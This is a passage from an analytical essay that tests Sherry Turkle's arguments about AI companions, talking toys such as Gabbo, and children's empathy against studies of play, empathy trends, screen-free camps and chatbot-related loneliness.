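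She makes a similar argument about older children and writing. In a Globe podcast excerpted in MIT News' *Social media came for our attention. Now AI comes for our attachment*, she said that children whose chatbots write for them learn to prompt and edit but not to think. In her preface, she gives the example of a love letter, where writing it yourself gives you a chance to find out what you feel that correcting a machine's draft does not. According to Cooperman, the book also cites a study in which students who had more outside help showed less "brain connectivity" while they wrote. Because the study took this measurement during the task, it provides little evidence about how well those students could reflect on their own lives afterwards.

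Turkle also thinks that children have stopped wondering about the machines. When they talk to her about chatbots, she writes, "there's no bubbling up of big questions, no curiosity about its nature". The first electronic toys led children to argue about life and what makes people special. If she is right, today's children are missing a chance to think about themselves as well as about computers.

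There are more ordinary explanations. A talking toy was a novelty in 1980, while a child in 2026 has heard machines talk since birth and has adults nearby who will say "it's just AI" before the question comes up. Turkle herself says that children had learned to ignore how computers worked within a few years of her first studies, so at least some of this curiosity disappeared long before chatbots arrived. Children may also have views about a question they don't raise. Many of those in the Robovie study would not call the robot either living or not living, which suggests that they had thought about it.

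### Fourteen children and Gabbo

For several years Turkle's claims about play had little to do with generative AI toys, because hardly anyone had watched children use one. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* summarises what it calls the first systematic study of how such toys may affect development up to the age of five. The year-long project, AI in the Early Years, focused on areas of high socio-economic disadvantage. Researchers surveyed early years educators, then held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. They also filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a talking soft toy made by Curio Interactive, and afterwards interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help conversation. Sim, in *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child ‘Psychological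 Safety’ Concerns*, gives the children's ages as three to five.

Gabbo was poor at pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it answered "I can't open the present" and changed the subject. It also struggled when more than one person joined in, and it sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's. Several children became visibly frustrated when it didn't seem to be listening.

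Gabbo handled feelings no better. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it replied with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, said it was "a happy little bot" and asked what they should talk about next. The researchers worry that a child may take such an answer to mean the sadness was unimportant. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, adds that children may start telling a toy, rather than a grown-up, about their feelings and get no comfort from either.

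Most parents and educators in the study thought AI toys could help children's communication skills, and one parent said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, a paper on a consultation with people who work in the early years sector, reports that they feared the toys' unknown effects, especially on privacy and safeguarding, but thought the toys might help language development. The Cambridge team did not measure whether anyone's language improved. The team recommends limits on how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them, and advises parents to keep the toys in shared rooms and join in the play.

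The researchers kept the sample small so that they could watch closely, and each child was meeting the toy for the first time. The study had no ordinary teddy bear for comparison and no later visit. Its account of how one toy behaved with 14 children reflects badly on the toy's maker, but it can't show how such toys shape an inner life.

It also supports Turkle less directly than it seems to, because her argument is about toys that work well, and Gabbo's worst moments came when it misheard children or responded tactlessly. A better model would have unwrapped the imaginary present and exclaimed over the toy train inside. That would have charmed everyone in the room, but the toy would have decided what was in the box, while Gabbo left that to the child who had thought of the present. Gabbo also didn't stop another child from suggesting a game of hide-and-seek. Pretend play evidently survives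 a first meeting with a talking toy, though these children had not grown up with one.

The case of the sad three-year-old is better evidence for Turkle's view, or at least for Winnicott's. Gabbo encouraged the child to keep having fun, whereas a parent sitting nearby might have noticed the sadness, said nothing, and let the child stay sad for a minute.

### Imaginary friends

Children have always loved things that could not love them back. Many have imaginary friends and set a place for them at dinner, knowing that nobody is sitting there. A child who hugs the toy Gabbo may also be playing, and adults who worry about it may be mistaking play for belief. In a University of Cambridge study, children hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it, but Goodacre stressed that this might simply reflect their vivid imaginations.

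Turkle can reply that an imaginary friend is pure projection. The child makes up both sides of the friendship, so when the friend is jealous or refuses to go to bed, the jealousy and the refusal are the child's own, and she can try them out without getting into trouble. She can't do this in the same way with a chatbot, because a chatbot generates its own replies. Severson's interviews about the stuffed dog and the robot dinosaur support the distinction. Knowing that a chatbot is a machine may not help a child much if Turkle herself could be kept at her screen by an imitation of her mother.

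This reply is convincing about who does the imagining but less so about harm, because a child can own a Ropet and also have an imaginary friend, and may even invent a secret life for the Ropet. Turkle's argument about harm depends on the talking toy displacing play in which the child does the imagining. That could happen simply because the toy is easier, as television is easier than building with bricks, but the Cambridge team did not record what its 14 children played with once they got home.

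## Empathy and conversation

Turkle's best-known criticism of chatbots is that they make young people worse at dealing with other people. Her argument starts from a demanding definition of empathy. In her 2025 preface, she writes that empathy means putting yourself in another person's place, caring that you are there, and "committing to stay the course", which rules out getting bored and turning away.

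Psychologists usually settle for less. Their questionnaires ask whether people can see another's point of view and feel concern, but not whether they stay. Because Turkle makes commitment part of the definition, a chatbot lacks empathy however well it talks. Experiments can still test what she expects to happen to children. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Children learn empathy by talking with people face to face.
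2. They learn it through friction, meaning the disagreement, waiting, misunderstanding and demands that come with other people.
3. A chatbot soothes and affirms, has no stake in the conversation and demands nothing, so talking to it involves almost no friction.
4. Young people who practise on chatbots therefore lose skill with people, which Turkle calls "deskilling".
5. They also start to judge people by what a chatbot delivers, find them disappointing and go back to the chatbot.

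### Friction and deskilling

Turkle values the kind of friction that arises when two children quarrel over the rules of a game and have to work out what the other wants in order to keep playing. In a 2024 NPR interview that WFDD published, she said that "vulnerability is really where empathy is born", and gave the example of a married man with a chatbot "girlfriend". He took his fears and anxieties to the chatbot, which had no troubles of its own, because his wife was busy with their children.

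Turkle told Hayes that for many people pretend empathy becomes "empathy enough". They get used to a listener with whom they can't make mistakes, and then find fault with the people around them. Cole quotes the book as saying that people who talk to chatbots lose the skills they need with humans, "so chatbots start to feel like a better option". The loss of skill and the disappointment reinforce each other.

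In a passage of the book that Cooperman quotes, Turkle makes a stronger claim about children, predicting that generations who grow up with "an ideal self-object in their pocket" will not develop the capacity for human reciprocity. "Self-object" comes from the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut, who used it for a person we experience as part of ourselves and who is there to steady or admire us. Small children treat their parents this way and gradually discover that parents have needs too, but a chatbot has no needs for them to discover.

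"Deskilling" describes adults better than children. An adult who has stopped having difficult conversations once knew how to have them and could probably learn again, whereas a child who never had them has no earlier skill to relearn. The child's situation would be worse, but most children who use a chatbot have other people to talk to, and their siblings and classmates still argue with them whether they like it or not.

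Some of Turkle's supporting evidence is thin. According to Cooperman, the book describes teachers whose pupils "don't seem able to put themselves in the place of other children". Turkle had reported the same complaint in *Reclaiming Conversation* in 2015, years before pupils confided in chatbots, so chatbots can't have caused the problem in those earlier pupils. She also writes that people's mirror neurons, brain cells thought to respond to other people's actions, go into "a kind of overdrive" when a chatbot offers no inner state to reflect. Neuroscientists still dispute what these cells do in humans, and letters and novels also lack a face for the reader to respond to.

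The claim about disappointment is easier to check. In the 2025 Common Sense Media survey, about a third of the teenagers who had used AI companions found those conversations at least as satisfying as talking with friends, while most found them less satisfying. One would not expect this if chatbots generally made human company disappointing. But a third is a lot of teenagers, and the survey could not show whether their friendships had been any better before they used AI companions.

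### Empathy scores fell, then rose

Turkle's worry about empathy predates chatbots, and she has long supported it with a study of American students. *Changes in dispositional empathy in American college students over time* (Konrath, O'Brien and Hsing, 2011) combined 72 samples, totaling 13,737 students, who had answered parts of the same questionnaire between 1979 and 2009. Scores for empathic concern, or feeling for people in trouble, fell most, but scores for perspective taking fell too.

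Konrath said in the university's announcement (Medical Xpress, 2010) that students were "about 40 percent lower in empathy" than those of 20 or 30 years earlier and that the biggest drop came after 2000. Turkle repeated the 40 percent figure in *Reclaiming Conversation* and linked it to digital communication.

Students in 2009 did score lower on empathy than earlier students, but they had not lost 40 percent of it. Language Log's *Psycho kids today* estimated from the published graph that average empathic concern had fallen from about 3.9 to 3.5, or roughly 10 percent. The 40 percent figure probably describes how far the average student had dropped in a ranking of earlier students. When most people give similar answers, a small change in score moves someone a long way down such a ranking.

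Konrath, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Kids Are Alright*, later added two large national surveys of young people, extended the data to 2018, and found that empathy declined until 2008 and began to rise after the Great Recession. Konrath (2024) published the update in *Empathy trends in American youth between 1979 and 2018*. In a small study of 178 students, *Is Trait Empathy Still Declining in American College Students?*, Vitaglione and Van Allen (2024) found that an emotional measure of empathy had begun to rise but a cognitive one was still falling.

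This timing doesn't fit Turkle's argument well. Empathy rose in the years after the iPhone went on sale in 2007, as American teenagers got smartphones and moved their social lives onto them. Phones might still have lowered empathy while something else, perhaps the recession, raised it more. But in China, where smartphones also spread, college students' empathy scores fell between 2009 and 2019, according to *Empathy Changes Among Chinese College Students in the Context of Marketization*, which relates the decline to wider moral and social change.

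All these figures rely on students' descriptions of themselves, and some students may have become more or less willing to call themselves caring without any change in their empathy. The American data take away Turkle's best precedent, the idea that an earlier technology had already driven empathy down, but they end before ChatGPT existed, so they can't show whether chatbots affect empathy.

### Five days at camp

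Turkle's other favourite study is more hopeful. *Five days at outdoor education camp without screens improves preteen skills with nonverbal emotion cues* (Yalda Uhls and colleagues, 2014) compared two groups of sixth-graders from one public school in Southern California. Fifty-one spent five days at a nature camp that allowed no phones, televisions or computers. The other 54 stayed at school and used their screens as usual.

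Before and after the camp, the campers and the children who stayed behind named the emotions in 48 photographs of faces and described how actors felt in short videos. The campers' average number of mistakes on the photographs fell from about 14 to about 9. The other children also improved, presumably because they had seen the test before, but by less. On the videos, only the campers improved.

The campers gave up screens, but they also hiked, shared cabins and spent all day in a group, and camp may help whether or not it bans phones. *The Influence of Structured Nature Experiences on Youth*, a review of research on summer camps, found 11 papers that reported benefits for communication and relationships, and it attributes some of those benefits to camp staff and shared cabins. To separate the two explanations, Uhls's team would have needed a third group that went to the same camp with their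 phones. The team also did not randomly assign individual children to camp or school, or test the children again months later.

Research on everyday technology use only weakly supports the screen explanation. *Is Technology Enhancing or Hindering Interpersonal Communication?* reports only a marginal link between technology use and people's ability to read emotion in faces. It even suggests that looking at photographs and videos online might give people practice at this.

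Reading a face is also only a small part of empathy as Turkle defines it, since a bully may be excellent at noticing fear. Still, the result fits her view that children learn from being together, even if the company mattered more than the absence of phones. It is harder to reconcile with her gloomier predictions, because if 11- and 12-year-olds can improve this much in five days, whatever screens had done to them was not permanent.

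### Loneliness as cause and effect

If teenagers who use AI companions are lonelier than others, the companions may have made them lonely, or the teenagers may have turned to companions because they were already lonely. Turkle's argument about harm depends on the first explanation. The second is a reason to worry about who uses these products, but it leaves open whether the products make them lonelier.

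There is reasonable evidence that less secure teenagers like chatbots more. Pilyoung Kim and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 saw two versions of a chatbot's advice about an everyday social problem. In one, the chatbot spoke warmly in the first person, like a friend, and in the other it made clear that it was not human. The young people more often preferred the friendly version, and those who did had poorer relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than the rest. Participants only read transcripts, so the experiment did not test the effects of months of conversation.

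For *AI Technology Panic* (2024), Shunsen Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. Those with more anxiety and depression in the first survey were more likely to depend on AI by the second, but early dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. That counts against the claim of harm, although the team measured neither loneliness nor empathy and asked about AI in general rather than AI companions.

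In *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, a 2026 opinion article for paediatricians, Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker take a position close to Turkle's. They expect chatbots to attract lonely teenagers, who will then "lose practice" in the awkward moments that build trust and social competence. But they present no new data on teenagers' skills, and they support the point about loneliness with a trial of adults.

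That trial, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, controlled some of what people did with the chatbot, which surveys of teenagers cannot do. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Those who chose to use it most each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

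Turkle would recognise that pattern, but the researchers did not assign how much people used the chatbot, so people having a lonely month may simply have talked to it more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot. The researchers did assign the type of conversation, and personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but also tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. None of the 981 participants was a child, and a 14-year-old still learning how friendship works could respond quite differently.

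### Chatbots for teenagers with nobody else

The hardest cases for Turkle's argument are teenagers who already face plenty of friction. A gay boy in a hostile town, or a girl whose classmates imitate her stammer, may learn little empathy from being mocked. A patient AI companion might be a relief to them, and perhaps let them practise saying something before they say it to a person.

In the Common Sense Media survey, 39 percent of teenagers who had used a companion said they had practised skills with it, such as starting a conversation or expressing a feeling, and then applied them in real life. This figure relies on the teenagers' own judgment of their progress, as the researchers did not ask the people they had talked to.

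There is also some evidence that chatbots can help people in a crisis. WFDD mentions a study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. About 30 of them, or 3 percent, said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The students surveyed were lonelier than students usually are, and they had chosen Replika for themselves. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 30 would have recovered anyway. It also can't show how many people had stopped using the app after it harmed them, but the 30 reports are still too serious to dismiss.

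According to the summary of Turkle's September 2026 interview with Children and Screens, a research institute, chatbot therapy "may provide short term support" but cannot replicate a caring human therapist. Turkle also argues that a machine gives no practice in dealing with people, because it has no feelings to hurt.

Turkle is partly right. A chatbot may help a shy boy find the words to invite a classmate to the cinema, but it can't give him the experience of being turned down by someone he will see on Monday. The rehearsal still matters, since he may never ask without it. Whether it helps depends on what he does next, and a chatbot that encouraged him to ask the classmate would be more useful than one that kept him talking.

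Turkle also objects to how the choice arises. When Laine Perfas asked her about chatbots as a cheap answer to overstretched services, she said that governments were cutting money for therapy and social work while technology companies made loneliness worse and then offered to cure it. "It's the oldest game in the technology industry playbook," she said. This is a fair answer to a health minister who wants to replace counsellors, but it does not help the girl with the stammer, who needs support now.

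Andrew McDiarmid raises the same problem in his Los Angeles Review of Books review of *Artificial Intimacy*, which Turkle's website excerpts. He notes her admission that sometimes all the real has going for it "is that it actually is real". That may satisfy an adult with a husband, friends and a garden club, but a bullied teenager could reasonably ask for more. Turkle's best reply would be that the teenager needs a club, a kinder school or one good friend. Radesky and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors help such teenagers find offline activities that interest them.

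Other reviewers have been more willing to agree with her. Jennifer Szalai, in The New York Times, found that Turkle's closing charge, that AI has encouraged a descent into "passivity and post-truth", rings "terribly true". The charge may be true, but it extends the argument from a child's friendships to the health of a democracy, and none of the studies of empathy or loneliness goes that far. Szalai also picks out Turkle's better observation that people find chatbots relaxing "because the real slips away", which is what attracts someone whose real life is frightening. MIT News' *Why Confiding Your Woes to a Robot Isn’t Going to Help* quotes the same observation.

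### Keeping phones out of the kitchen

Turkle's advice to families is modest compared with her warnings. In her preface, she asks them to keep phones out of five "sacred spaces": the kitchen, the dining room, the bedroom, the car and the classroom. She wants families to eat together and talk, and towns to look after the parks, libraries and teen centres where young people meet. She writes that we can forget conversation but can also remember it.

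The advice about meals has some direct support. For *Smartphone use undermines enjoyment of face-to-face social interactions* (2018), Ryan Dwyer, Kostadin Kushlev and Elizabeth Dunn sent more than 300 people to eat at a restaurant with friends or family. They randomly assigned some groups to keep their phones on the table and others to put them away. People with phones on the table felt more distracted and enjoyed the company a little less. The researchers studied only a single meal and measured enjoyment, not empathy.

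A longer break from devices may be harder at first. *Digital Detox Among Adolescents at Summer Camp*, an article for camp nurses, warns that teenagers who give up their devices can become anxious and sleep badly, but says their social skills and mood will probably benefit.

Keeping phones out of the kitchen gives parents and children a chance to talk, but someone still has to ask a question and listen to the answer. *Reclaiming Conversation* (2015), First Things' review of Turkle's earlier book, complained that she treated smartphones as the start of a problem that the telephone, television and video games had already caused. Many families ate in silence in front of the television in 1975.

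Of the five places, the bedroom probably matters most for AI companions, because a teenager is more likely to confide in a chatbot there than over dinner. A ban on phones would not cover talking toys, which need their own rule. Radesky and colleagues add that parents can use phone controls to block companion apps and should talk regularly with their children about what AI cannot do and how companies profit from it.

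Turkle similarly advises anyone who uses a chatbot for company to keep reminding themselves that it is a program. In a line from the book that the Financial Times review quotes and MIT News reprints, she says that the more we recognise "our vulnerability to the virtual", the better we can commit to the real. But the children who met Cog, and Turkle's own evening with "Harriet", give little reason to rely on such reminders. A parent can rely more on taking the phone out of the bedroom at night than on leaving it there with a reminder.
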